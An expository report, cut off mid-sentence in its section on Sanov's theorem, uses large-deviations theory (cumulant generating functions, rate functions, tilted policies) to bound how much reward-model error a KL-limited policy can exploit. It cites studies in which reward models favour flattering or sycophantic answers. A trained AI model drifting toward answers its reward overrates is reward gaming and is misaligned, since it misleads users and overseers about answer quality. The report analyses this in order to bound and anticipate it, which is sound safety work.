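# Rate functions and the largest proxy error a KL-limited policy can exploit

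## Proxy error, KL divergence and the question of how much error a budget allows

Developers train language models and other AI systems to earn a high score. The score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so training can push a system toward outputs that the score overrates. Many training methods therefore limit how far the system may move from its starting point. Rate functions show how much overrating a given amount of movement allows. They come from large deviations theory, the branch of probability concerned with how unlikely it is for an average to land far from its expected value.

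### Policies, scores and errors

A policy is a probability distribution over outputs. For a language model, the outputs are complete answers to a prompt. Given a fixed prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the model draws its answer at random according to those probabilities. The *base policy*, written π0, is the reference distribution from which developers measure how far later policies have moved. It is usually the model before this stage of training.

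The *proxy score* is the number a policy is trained to increase. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. The *true value* of an answer is its actual quality, on the same scale. It can't be measured directly, and experimenters often use a second, stronger reward model as a substitute. The *proxy error* of an answer is its score minus its true value, so a positive error means that the score overrates the answer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, call the same difference the preference residual.

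Flattery is a familiar source of such errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions for which each model gave its top score to the right answer. Adding a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer made the models favour the user's answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The highest rate came from an older model, but a much newer one reached 58 per cent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compared 64 generated answers endorsing a user's false belief with 64 correcting it, for each of many prompts. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

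Reward models can err in either direction on length, and a bias in one model need not appear in another. The older reward model that Fein and colleagues tested overrated long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, gave long answers lower scores even when they were correct. Reward models can also overrate confident wording. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which appending a higher stated confidence to an otherwise identical answer raised its score.

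A toy case makes the bookkeeping concrete. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one candid and one flattering.

| | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 1 | 2 |
| Proxy error | 0 | 2 |
| Probability under π0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Error minus its base-policy average (X) | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The average error under the base policy π0 is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Subtracting it from each error gives the last row, the centred error X, which averages zero under π0. The *exploited error* of a new policy π is the average of X under π, written Eπ[X]. If training raises the flattering answer's probability to one half, the exploited error is 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is also how much the gap between the average score and the average true value widens, as the score rises from 1.1 to 1.5 and the true value falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

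Centring subtracts the base policy's average error, so exploited error counts only what training adds. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same three points, X = 0 everywhere. This is correct because a constant changes no ranking and training cannot exploit it. But centring also excludes faults the base policy already has. The base policy in the table flatters one time in ten, and exploited error omits the resulting 0.2 points of overrating even though they remain after training.

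### Measuring movement in nats

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the log of how much likelier the new policy makes them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. For the two-answer policy that flatters half the time,

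KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.51 nats.

Flattering one time in five instead of one in ten costs only 0.04 nats. Flattering every time costs log 10, or 2.30.

The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. It is not symmetric, and swapping π and π0 in the half-and-half example gives 0.37. It is infinite if π can produce an output that π0 cannot. A policy with finite KL can therefore give only answers that π0 could already give, though some may be extremely rare under π0.

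For real language models, the sum over answers has far too many terms to compute, but the logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, the word fragments a model emits one at a time. Software can therefore estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the new policy and adding up the differences in log-probability across each answer's tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method. Even a small average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer.

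### Why training limits KL, and two ways of doing it

A reward model learns from comparisons between answers from an earlier policy, and its scores are most trustworthy on similar answers. A policy optimized for the score without restraint ends up producing answers unlike any that the human labellers saw, where the errors may be large. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adopted a KL penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The penalty also kept the text varied and on topic. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human raters gave poor marks to models trained with a penalty coefficient of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

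Practice has since divided over whether to use a KL penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point to two large training efforts from 2025 that left it out, one of which scored answers by fixed rules rather than a learned model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes the same trend, but also cites work in which carefully designed KL terms improved both reasoning and training stability. Wang and colleagues also object in principle that limiting KL contains the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy. That seems right, and true of any bound based on KL. Such a bound can still be used without the penalty, though. Wang and colleagues set their penalty to zero and still measured how far each policy had moved, and a KL bound can be applied to that measurement.

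Developers who do limit KL can charge for it or ration it. A *penalty* subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the objective:

maximise Eπ[score] − β KL(π‖π0).

A *cap* leaves the objective alone and restricts the choice of policy:

maximise Eπ[score] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ D.

The number D is the *KL budget*. The coefficient β is the number of points of score that the penalty deducts per nat of divergence, so the policy's divergence at a fixed β depends on the scores. In the two-answer example, the best policy under a penalty multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(g/β), where g is the flattering answer's lead in score. With β = 0.5 and a lead of one point, the policy flatters 45 per cent of the time and diverges by 0.41 nats. If the reward model overrates flattery by one more point, the lead becomes two points, and at the same β the policy flatters 86 per cent of the time and diverges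 by 1.58 nats. The penalty allowed more divergence when the score became less accurate, whereas a cap of 0.41 nats would have held the policy at 45 per cent.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2 per cent per step when KL was above a target and lowering it when KL was below, which made the penalty act almost like a cap. In one set of runs, the target was 8 nats.

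Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that the penalty weight β is the Lagrange multiplier of the capped problem, and that sweeping β through its range recovers the highest average score at every budget. This requires the highest average to be finite, which is not guaranteed when errors can be arbitrarily large. The cap is more convenient for a worst-case question because D directly sets how far the policy may go.

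### The cumulant generating function

How much error a budget can buy depends on how the errors are spread under the base policy, on how large they get and how often. The *cumulant generating function* packs that information into one curve:

Λ(t) = log E0[exp(tX)], for t ≥ 0,

where E0 is the average under π0. At t = 0 the exponential equals 1 for every output, so Λ(0) = 0. As t grows, exp(tX) gives more and more weight to the outputs that the score overrates most, and Λ(t) increasingly reflects them alone.

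The name comes from the derivatives at zero, which statisticians call cumulants. The first derivative is

Λ′(t) = E0[X exp(tX)] / E0[exp(tX)],

which at t = 0 is E0[X], the mean. Differentiating again gives

Λ″(t) = E0[X² exp(tX)] / E0[exp(tX)] − Λ′(t)²,

which at t = 0 is E0[X²] − E0[X]², the variance. (Both statements assume that Λ is finite near zero.) Because X is centred, its mean is zero, and if its variance is σ² then Λ(t) is close to σ²t²/2 for small t. Near zero, then, the curve depends on the variance and on nothing else about the errors.

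A fair coin shows what happens further out. Let the error be +1 or −1, each with probability one half under the base policy. Then

Λ(t) = log( (exp(t) + exp(−t)) / 2 ) = log cosh t.

The coin's cumulant generating function, log cosh t, has first derivative tanh t and second derivative 1 − tanh² t. At t = 0 these equal 0 and 1, the coin's mean and variance. The function is almost exactly t²/2 at t = 0.1, but at t = 3 it is 2.31, where t²/2 would give 4.5. By then it is very close to the line t − log 2. The line's slope, 1, is the largest possible error, and its intercept is −log 2 because that error has probability one half.

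Many kinds of error have no largest value, and then the behaviour of Λ at larger t depends on the *tail*, meaning how fast the probability of exceeding a level x shrinks as x grows. When x goes from 5 to 10, this probability falls by a factor of nearly forty quadrillion for a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. It falls by a factor of 148 if the probability is exp(−x), an exponential tail, and by a factor of 8 if it is 1/x³. Λ(t) is finite for every t with the normal distribution, but only up to a threshold with the exponential tail. The 1/x³ law is an example of *heavy-tailed error*, in which large values are so likely that Λ(t) is infinite for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues similarly define heavy tails as those that shrink more slowly than any exponential.

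How much proxy error a KL budget allows depends on the tail of the error under the base policy. Mroueh (2024) made the same point about the score in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. The tail of the score under the base policy limits how much a given KL can raise the average score, and no algorithm can exceed that limit.

### The question

Fix a base policy, the centred error X and a budget D. Among all policies π with KL(π‖π0) ≤ D, how large can the exploited error be? In symbols, the question asks for

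sup { Eπ[X] : KL(π‖π0) ≤ D },

where the supremum is the least number that no permitted policy exceeds. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ask the same thing about reward, namely the greatest gain that a fixed KL budget allows. Here the error takes the place of the reward, and the answer turns out to depend on the base policy and the error only through Λ.

This is a worst case over policies. The supremum ranges over every distribution on outputs, including many that no actual network could represent, so it holds for any training algorithm that stays within the budget. It also assumes a policy chosen to maximize the error. Developers instead train to raise the score, which includes true value as well as error, so raising the score does not always raise the error. In the table, the flattering answer has both the higher score and the larger error, so maximizing the score within the budget also maximizes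 the exploited error. If the flattering answer had scored 0.9 instead of 2, the score would still overrate it by 0.9 points, but training would move the policy toward candour and the exploited error would be negative. The worst case at the same budget would still be a policy that flatters more than the base policy does.

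## From the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the rate function

If there are only two possible answers, a policy's average error determines how often it gives each one, and therefore its divergence from the base policy. With three answers, many policies can have the same average error, and some of them diverge from the base policy by far more nats than others.

Suppose the score overrates three possible answers by 0, 1 and 3 points, and the base policy gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The average error is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.40. Now suppose training raises the average error to 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer has this average error, and its divergence from the base policy is log(1/0.25) = 1.386 nats. Another policy reaches the same average by giving the worst answer 27 per cent of the time, taking probability from the other two in proportion. Its divergence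 is 0.262 nats. The smallest divergence possible at this average error is 0.2245 nats. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality can be used to find the policy that achieves this minimum and to prove that no policy has a smaller divergence at the same average error.

### The inequality

The proof compares every policy with a *tilted policy*, which multiplies each output's base probability by exp(tX) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

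πt(y) = π0(y) exp( tX(y) − Λ(t) ).

The number t is the *tilt parameter*. If one answer's error is one point larger than another's, tilting multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(t). The rescaling factor is exp(−Λ(t)), so the tilted policy exists whenever Λ(t) is finite.

The only other ingredient is that KL divergence is never negative. Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, derives this from the fact that s log s is at least s − 1 for every s ≥ 0, with equality only at s = 1. For two policies π and ρ with finite KL(π‖ρ), let s(y) = π(y)/ρ(y). Then

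KL(π‖ρ) = Σ ρ(y) s(y) log s(y) ≥ Σ ρ(y) (s(y) − 1) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Now take any policy π and split its log-ratio to the base policy at the tilted policy:

log( π/π0 ) = log( π/πt ) + log( πt/π0 ) = log( π/πt ) + tX − Λ(t).

Averaging both sides over outputs drawn from π gives

KL(π‖π0) = KL(π‖πt) + t Eπ[X] − Λ(t).

The term KL(π‖πt) is at least zero, and dropping it leaves the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality*, named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan:

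t Eπ[X] − Λ(t) ≤ KL(π‖π0).

The two sides differ by KL(π‖πt), so they are equal only when π is the tilted policy πt. If Λ(t) is infinite, the left side is minus infinity and the inequality holds trivially. Petersen proves the result for bounded functions. Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, state it for any non-negative function.

### A least cost and a largest error

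The inequality holds for every t at once, so we may choose whichever t gives the strongest conclusion. Suppose first that a policy's average error is x. Its divergence is then at least tx − Λ(t) for every t ≥ 0, and the strongest of these lower bounds is the *rate function*:

I(x) = sup over t ≥ 0 of { tx − Λ(t) }.

Mathematicians call this operation the Legendre transform of Λ. On a graph, tx is a straight line through the origin with slope x, and I(x) is the greatest height by which that line rises above the curve Λ. (The same function measures how unlikely a chance average is.)

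Suppose instead that the policy has a budget D. Dividing the inequality by t gives Eπ[X] ≤ (D + Λ(t))/t for every t > 0, and therefore

V(D) ≤ inf over t > 0 of { (D + Λ(t))/t },

where V(D) is the *exploitable-error curve*, the largest exploited error possible with budget D. A very small t gives a poor bound because D/t is huge. A very large t gives a bound close to the largest possible error, which is true of any policy. The best t usually lies in between.

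The two optimisations contain the same information. For any x and any D ≥ 0, these three statements are equivalent:

x ≤ (D + Λ(t))/t for every t > 0

tx − Λ(t) ≤ D for every t > 0

I(x) ≤ D.

Multiplying the first line by t > 0 gives the second. The third line adds only the case t = 0, where tx − Λ(t) is zero and can't exceed D. So the infimum in the bound on V(D) is the largest x whose rate I(x) is at most D. Conversely, I(x) is the smallest D at which that infimum reaches x.

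A direct argument gives the same relation when both problems have a best policy. Rey-Bellet (2026), in *Quantum Robustness via Sandwiched Rényi Divergences*, observes that V(D) is at least x exactly when the least divergence needed to reach x is at most D, because both mean that some policy has an average error of at least x and a divergence of at most D. V and the least divergence, as a function of x, are therefore inverses of each other, but only in the generalised sense, because V can have a flat stretch. Once a policy produces only the worst outputs, a larger divergence budget does not increase V.

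### The tilted policy reaches the bound

So far, I(x) is only a lower bound on the required KL divergence, and the infimum is only an upper bound on the error. Both bounds are tight because the tilted policies attain them.

The average error of πt is E0[X exp(tX)]/E0[exp(tX)], which is Λ′(t). For its divergence, note that log(πt/π0) = tX − Λ(t) at every output. Averaging this under πt gives

KL(πt‖π0) = tΛ′(t) − Λ(t).

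Let D be this divergence. At the same t, the upper bound on V(D) becomes

(D + Λ(t))/t = ( tΛ′(t) − Λ(t) + Λ(t) )/t = Λ′(t),

which is the average error that πt already has. No policy with the same divergence can do worse.

It remains to check that every budget has a matching tilt. The derivative of tΛ′(t) − Λ(t) is tΛ″(t), and Λ″(t) is the variance of X under πt, which is positive unless X is constant. With finitely many outputs, the divergence therefore climbs steadily from zero as t grows. Its limit is log(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability of an output with the largest error. For every budget below that limit, exactly one t satisfies

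tΛ′(t) − Λ(t) = D,

and then V(D) = Λ′(t). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I*, a set of lecture notes, describes this as a trade of mean for divergence.

The limit log(1/p) is the *saturation budget*. At that budget, a policy can produce only the worst outputs, in the same relative proportions as the base policy. It multiplies the probability of each worst output by 1/p, so its divergence is log(1/p), and its average error is the largest possible.

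### The three answers worked through

The calculation is easier with the raw errors 0, 1 and 3 than with the centred ones, −0.4, 0.6 and 2.6. Subtracting 0.4 from every error multiplies all the weights exp(tX) by the same factor, which the rescaling removes, so the tilted policy is the same either way.

Before rescaling, the three weights are 0.70, 0.25 exp(t) and 0.05 exp(3t). For the average raw error to be 1, we need

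0.25 exp(t) + 3 × 0.05 exp(3t) = 0.70 + 0.25 exp(t) + 0.05 exp(3t).

The middle answer's term is zero because its error equals the target. The equation therefore reduces to 0.10 exp(3t) = 0.70, so exp(3t) = 7, exp(t) = 1.913 and t = 0.649. The weights are 0.700, 0.478 and 0.350, which sum to 1.528. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.458, 0.313 and 0.229 for the policy that reaches the target with the smallest KL divergence.

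Its divergence is t times the average raw error, minus the log of the sum:

0.6486 × 1 − log 1.5282 = 0.6486 − 0.4241 = 0.2245 nats.

Adding up the definition of KL term by term gives the same number:

0.458 log(0.458/0.70) + 0.313 log(0.313/0.25) + 0.229 log(0.229/0.05) = −0.1943 + 0.0703 + 0.3485 = 0.2245.

The average error rises from 0.40 to 1, so the exploited error is 0.60, which gives I(0.60) = 0.2245 and V(0.2245) = 0.60. The earlier policy that gave the worst answer 27 per cent of the time had the same average error but used 0.262 nats of KL divergence. By the identity behind the inequality, the extra 0.037 nats is that policy's divergence from the tilted policy.

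Other values of t trace out the rest of the curve.

| Tilt t | Probability of error 0 | Probability of error 1 | Probability of error 3 | Exploited error | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.649 | 0.458 | 0.313 | 0.229 | 0.600 | 0.2245 |
| log 3 = 1.099 | 0.250 | 0.268 | 0.482 | 1.314 | 0.854 |
| log 6 = 1.792 | 0.054 | 0.115 | 0.831 | 2.208 | 2.107 |
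| t → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.600 | 2.996 |

In the last row, the exploited error has saturated. The worst answer has base probability 1/20, so a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0 nats, from the base policy. With a KL limit of 5 nats, the exploited error is still 2.6, and I(x) is infinite for any x above 2.6.

As the KL budget grows, the probability of the middle answer first rises and then falls toward zero. At small budgets, giving this answer more often adds error and uses little KL, since the base policy already gives it a quarter of the time. At large budgets, moving that probability to the worst answer adds more error. A mild exploit can therefore disappear from a policy's outputs while the total exploited error keeps rising.

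Applying the same method to −X gives the lowest average error that a KL budget allows. With 0.2245 nats, a policy could reduce the average raw error from 0.40 to about 0.04. With log(1/0.70) = 0.357 nats, it could remove the error entirely by giving only the first answer. Removing the error takes much less KL divergence than maximising it in this example, because the base policy mostly gives accurately scored answers.

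### A tangent line, and diminishing returns

A drawing of Λ is enough to read off V. The tangent to the curve at t has slope Λ′(t). Followed back to the vertical axis, it meets the axis at height

Λ(t) − tΛ′(t) = −KL(πt‖π0).

The tangent's slope is thus the tilted policy's exploited error, and its vertical intercept is minus that policy's KL divergence. V(D) is the slope of the line through (0, −D) that is tangent to Λ at some t > 0. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) give this construction for worst-case losses in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*. For the three answers with D = 0.2245, the line touches Λ at t = 0.649 and has slope 0.60.

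The same drawing shows saturation. When there is a largest error, Λ approaches a straight line as t grows, as it did for the fair coin. That line has slope equal to the largest error and meets the vertical axis at −log(1/p). From that point or any lower point on the axis, no line is tangent to the curve at a finite t, and V(D) stays at the largest error.

The curve V is concave, so each extra nat of budget raises it by no more than the one before. For fixed t, (D + Λ(t))/t is a straight line in D with slope 1/t, and V(D) is the infimum of these lines over t. Midway between two budgets, each line equals the average of its values at the two ends, and neither value is below V at that end. Every line at the midpoint is therefore at least the average of V at the two ends, and so is V. The same argument, with a weighted average, works for any other point between them.

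Mixing policies gives another way to see this. Take one policy that exploits the most error possible within a small KL budget and another that does so within a large one, and toss a fair coin to decide which of them answers. The mixture's exploited error is the average of the two policies' errors. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most the average of theirs, so the mixture fits within the budget halfway between the two. The best policy for that halfway budget therefore exploits at least as much error as the mixture.

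For the three answers, the first nat of KL divergence allows 1.44 points of exploited error, the second adds 0.70, and the third adds 0.45. The error reaches its maximum just below 3 nats.

Below saturation, the slope of V at a given budget is 1/t, where t is the matching tilt. At 0.2245 nats it is 1.54 points per nat, at 0.854 nats it is 0.91, and at 2.107 nats it is 0.56. This slope is also a penalty weight. Dividing the Donsker–Varadhan inequality by t and writing β = 1/t shows that

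the maximum over π of { Eπ[X] − β KL(π‖π0) } = βΛ(1/β),

and the tilted policy with t = 1/β attains it. A policy that maximises error under a penalty of β points per nat moves away from the base policy until one more nat would gain only β points. The capped problem then becomes a search over penalties:

V(D) = inf over β > 0 of { βD + βΛ(1/β) }.

The straight lines also give a ceiling that is easy to use. A single positive t with Λ(t) finite guarantees, for every budget, that

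V(D) ≤ Λ(t)/t + D/t.

For a fixed t, the exploited error is at most a constant plus a multiple of the budget D. With t = log 3, the bound for the three answers is 0.537 + 0.910 D. It is exact at 0.854 nats, the KL divergence of the policy tilted by that t, and very close at 1 nat, where it gives 1.447 and the true value is 1.443. It is loose at 0.2245 nats, where it gives 0.742 and the true value is 0.600. An overseer who knows Λ at only one t therefore has a valid bound at every budget, but it is tight only near the budget that matches that t.

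### Errors with no largest value

A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its errors have a largest value. But that value may be so rare that no realistic budget comes near saturation, in which case an unbounded distribution describes the errors better. The inequality and the equivalence between its two bounds still hold for such a distribution, but a matching tilted policy exists only under certain conditions, which Breuer and Csiszár give in full.

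They study the lowest average payoff, so their signs are reversed here to fit the largest average error. They assume only that X has a finite average under the base distribution. Let T be the upper end of the range of t for which Λ(t) is finite; it may be infinite. A tilted policy uses the budget exactly and attains V(D) if three conditions hold:

- If the errors have a least upper limit, D is smaller than log(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability of an error exactly at that limit.
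- T is greater than zero.
- If T, Λ(T) and the slope Λ′(T) are all finite, D is at most TΛ′(T) − Λ(T).

Normally distributed errors meet all three at every budget, because they have no upper limit and Λ is finite everywhere. Errors distributed uniformly on an interval also meet them. These errors have an upper limit, but the probability of hitting it is zero, so the saturation budget is infinite and V approaches the limit without reaching it.

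If the first condition fails, the policy has saturated. If the second fails, the error is heavy-tailed, and Breuer and Csiszár prove that V(D) is infinite at every positive budget. If the third fails, V(D) is finite but no policy attains it, which can happen with some exponential tails. In all three cases, V(D) is still the infimum of (D + Λ(t))/t over t > 0, counted as infinite if Λ(t) is infinite for every t > 0. An overseer can therefore compute V(D) without checking the conditions, which matter for finding a policy that attains it.

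### The same inversion in control, finance and learning theory

Engineers and economists worked out this calculation for problems other than policy training. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, considered controllers designed around a model of the random noise that disturbs a machine. The real noise may follow a different distribution, so they limited its KL divergence from the model, which they call relative entropy, and analysed the worst performance within that limit. Petersen's later overview solves the problem with a Lagrange multiplier τ, which reduces a search over all noise distributions to a search over one positive number. The limit in that work can grow with the size of a signal from the machine. When it is a constant D, Petersen's minimum over τ becomes the formula for V(D), with t =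 1/τ.

Dupuis and colleagues also show where a KL limit stops being informative. When noise acts continuously in time, a model with even slightly the wrong noise strength has infinite divergence from the true process, so the inequality doesn't bound the true cost. They therefore choose a broader design model. The corresponding problem for a trained policy would arise if it could produce an answer to which the base policy gave probability zero.

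In finance, the uncertain distribution describes market conditions, and X is the payoff of a portfolio. Breuer and Csiszár credit the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent with first using KL limits in this setting, in 2001. Breuer and Csiszár measure risk as the worst expected payoff within such a limit, with the sign reversed. They also note that swapping the objective and the constraint gives an older problem in statistics, maximum-entropy inference, in which a statistician who knows only an average looks for the distribution closest to a prior guess. The tilted distribution solves both problems. Actuaries already knew it as the Esscher transform, and physicists as the canonical distribution, in which t corresponds to inverse temperature.

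Breuer and Csiszár say that an analyst has to choose the size of the limit because no theory supplies it. Developers have an easier task, because they can estimate a trained policy's divergence by sampling from it. They may also have more reason to take the worst case seriously. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of decisions made against a worst-case distribution, call the search for that distribution "nature's subproblem". Natural noise isn't selected to do a controller the most harm, whereas training selects for high scores, which overrated answers often have.

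Rey-Bellet notes that a worst case of this kind is what the finance literature calls a coherent risk measure, which implies that it is *subadditive*. If a proxy's error is the sum of two parts, say one from flattery and one from length, the exploitable error of the whole at budget D is at most the sum of the parts' exploitable errors at the same budget. This is because a single policy has to exploit both parts at once, and the worst policy for one may not be the worst for the other. Adding separate estimates for each fault therefore gives a safe upper limit, though possibly a loose one.

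Learning theorists apply the inequality to a different proxy, a trained model's average loss on its training data, which they use to estimate its average loss on new data. The proxy's error is the gap between the two losses. In *PAC-Bayes* theory, a prior distribution over possible models, fixed independently of the training data, corresponds to the base policy, and the distribution that training produces corresponds to the new policy. The trained distribution's KL divergence from the prior limits the average gap. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, extend such limits to losses with no upper bound, including losses whose cumulant generating function is bounded.

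In their setting, each PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for a value of t chosen before anyone sees the data, but the best t depends on the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point to published proofs that optimised t afterwards without correcting for the extra chances of being wrong. In the formula for V, Λ is a fixed function, so optimising over t needs no such correction.

The difficulty returns if a tester has to estimate Λ from samples. If a tester draws 20 answers from the base policy in the three-answer example, the probability that none of them is the worst answer is 0.95 to the power 20, or 36 per cent. A tester whose sample lacked the worst answer would conclude that no budget could push the average raw error above 1, although 3.0 nats can push it to 3. V is exact when computed from the true Λ, but at large budgets it depends on the part of Λ that a small sample is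 most likely to get wrong.

Rey-Bellet's systematic account (November 2026) treats these relations as standard and arranges them around four functions: the cumulant generating function, the best value under a penalty, the rate function, and V. Any one of them determines the others. The paper is about quantum mechanics, where a finite matrix σ replaces the base distribution and a second matrix L replaces X. A worst case always exists for finite matrices, so Breuer and Csiszár's conditions for unbounded errors have no counterpart there.

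Ordinary probability is the case in which σ and L commute, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied makes no difference. One choice of coordinates then makes both matrices diagonal. The diagonal of σ lists the probabilities pi, the diagonal of L lists the values xi, and the quantum cumulant generating function

log tr exp( log σ + tL )

becomes log Σ pi exp(txi), which is Λ(t). For the three answers, σ has 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 on its diagonal and L has −0.4, 0.6 and 2.6. When the matrices don't commute, applying the ordinary formula to the probabilities of measuring each value of L still gives a valid upper limit, but the true worst case can be smaller.

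## Why the same function measures the probability of a chance average

Suppose a tester draws 100 independent answers from the base policy and averages their proxy errors. In the three-answer example, the result is usually close to the base policy's average of 0.40, but it can be higher by chance. The probability that it reaches 1 or more is at most exp(−22.45), about 2 in 10 billion. The 22.45 is 100 times 0.2245, the divergence in nats that a policy needs for an average error of 1. The rate function takes its name from this older problem, in which I(x) is the exponential rate at which the probability of an average of x or more falls as the sample grows.

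### Cramér's question

An insurance company's total claims are a sum of many roughly independent amounts. By the central limit theorem, the normal distribution approximates the probability that such a sum deviates from its mean by more than a fixed number of standard deviations, and the approximation improves as the number of terms n grows. Insurers also worry about larger deviations. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, Cramér (1938) studied the ratio of the true probability to the normal one when the number of standard deviations grows with n. The central limit theorem doesn't determine this ratio, because both probabilities shrink to zero.

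The results rest on a condition about exponentials. There has to be some A > 0 such that

E0[exp(hX)] is finite whenever |h| < A.

Cramér's condition requires Λ to be finite on an interval around zero. Any policy with finitely many outputs meets it, but heavy-tailed error does not. Under this condition, Cramér proved that the ratio of the actual tail probability to its normal approximation stays close to 1 as long as the number of standard deviations grows more slowly than the sixth root of n. He also worked out the correction needed beyond that point.

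An average that exceeds its expected value by a fixed amount x lies much further out, at x√n/σ standard deviations. For this case Cramér added a second assumption, that the distribution has a smooth part, and found that the probability of exceeding x is

(1/√n) exp(−αn) (b0 + b1/n + …), with α = tΛ′(t) − Λ(t),

where t is the solution of Λ′(t) = x. The exponent α is the divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy, and therefore equals I(x). Tilting was also Cramér's method of proof.

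Cramér pointed out that α generally differs from the exponent a normal distribution would give. For the three answers, whose errors have variance 0.54, the normal exponent at x = 0.6 is 0.6²/(2 × 0.54) = 0.333 per draw, while the true one is 0.2245. With 100 draws, the normal approximation underestimates the probability of an average of 1 by a factor of tens of thousands.

### Chernoff's bound

In *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, Chernoff (1952) derived the same exponent while comparing statistical tests. Many tests add up a series of observations and reject a hypothesis if the total falls below a threshold. Chernoff compared two such tests by calculating how many more observations one test needs to match the other's error probabilities. To do this, he needed the probability of an extreme total.

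The upper bound that now carries Chernoff's name takes only a few lines. Let Sn be the sum of the centred errors of n independent draws from the base policy, and choose any t ≥ 0. Whenever Sn is at least nx, the quantity exp(t(Sn − nx)) is at least 1, and otherwise it is still positive. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability that Sn reaches nx:

P0(Sn ≥ nx) ≤ E0[exp(t(Sn − nx))].

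The draws are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the right-hand side equals

exp(−tnx) × exp(nΛ(t)) = exp(−n(tx − Λ(t))).

This holds for every t ≥ 0, and the largest value of tx − Λ(t) is I(x), so

P0(average error ≥ x) ≤ exp(−nI(x)).

The bound holds for every n. Chernoff wrote that the probability behaves roughly like mⁿ, where m is the smallest value of a moment generating function. In this report's notation, m = exp(−I(x)). For the three answers and an average error of 1, m is 0.80, so each additional draw lowers the bound by a fifth.

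Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, derives PAC-Bayes limits from the same step.

### A matching lower bound

An upper bound alone allows high averages to be far rarer than exp(−nI(x)). To rule this out, we first draw the n answers from the tilted policy πt whose average error is exactly x. Under πt, about half of all large samples have an average error of at least x. We then convert probabilities under πt back into probabilities under π0.

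For a single answer, the ratio π0/πt equals exp(−tX + Λ(t)). For n independent answers the ratios multiply to exp(−tSn + nΛ(t)). Since I(x) = tx − Λ(t) at this t, the product can also be written

exp(−nI(x)) × exp(−t(Sn − nx)).

Averaging this ratio over samples from πt, and counting only those with Sn ≥ nx, gives an exact formula:

P0(Sn ≥ nx) = exp(−nI(x)) × Et[ exp(−t(Sn − nx)), counted only if Sn ≥ nx ].

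The second factor is never more than 1, which proves Chernoff's bound again. It can't be very small either. Take a small number ε and keep only the samples whose average lies between x and x + ε. Each contributes at least exp(−tnε), and under πt their share approaches one half. Hence, for large n,

P0(Sn ≥ nx) ≥ (about ½) × exp(−n(I(x) + tε)).

The factor of one half has no effect on the exponent, and ε can be as small as we like. The exponent per draw therefore approaches I(x) from both sides. This is Cramér's theorem in its modern form:

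−(1/n) log P0(average error ≥ x) → I(x) as n grows.

Cramér's theorem no longer needs his assumption that the distribution has a smooth part. Dembo and Zeitouni (1991), in *Large Deviations and Applications*, credit Cramér with introducing the change of distribution to this problem and Chernoff with extending the theorem to general distributions.

### Counting sequences: Sanov's theorem

The proof by tilting shows that the exponent is a KL divergence, but counting makes the reason clearer. The 100 answers in the order they came form a sequence, and the number of times each answer appears is the *composition* of the sample. With three possible answers, 100 draws have 3¹⁰⁰ possible sequences but only 5,151 possible compositions.

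Take the composition with 46 candid answers (error 0), 31 middling ones (error 1) and 23 of the worst (error 3), which averages exactly 1. Any particular sequence with these counts has probability

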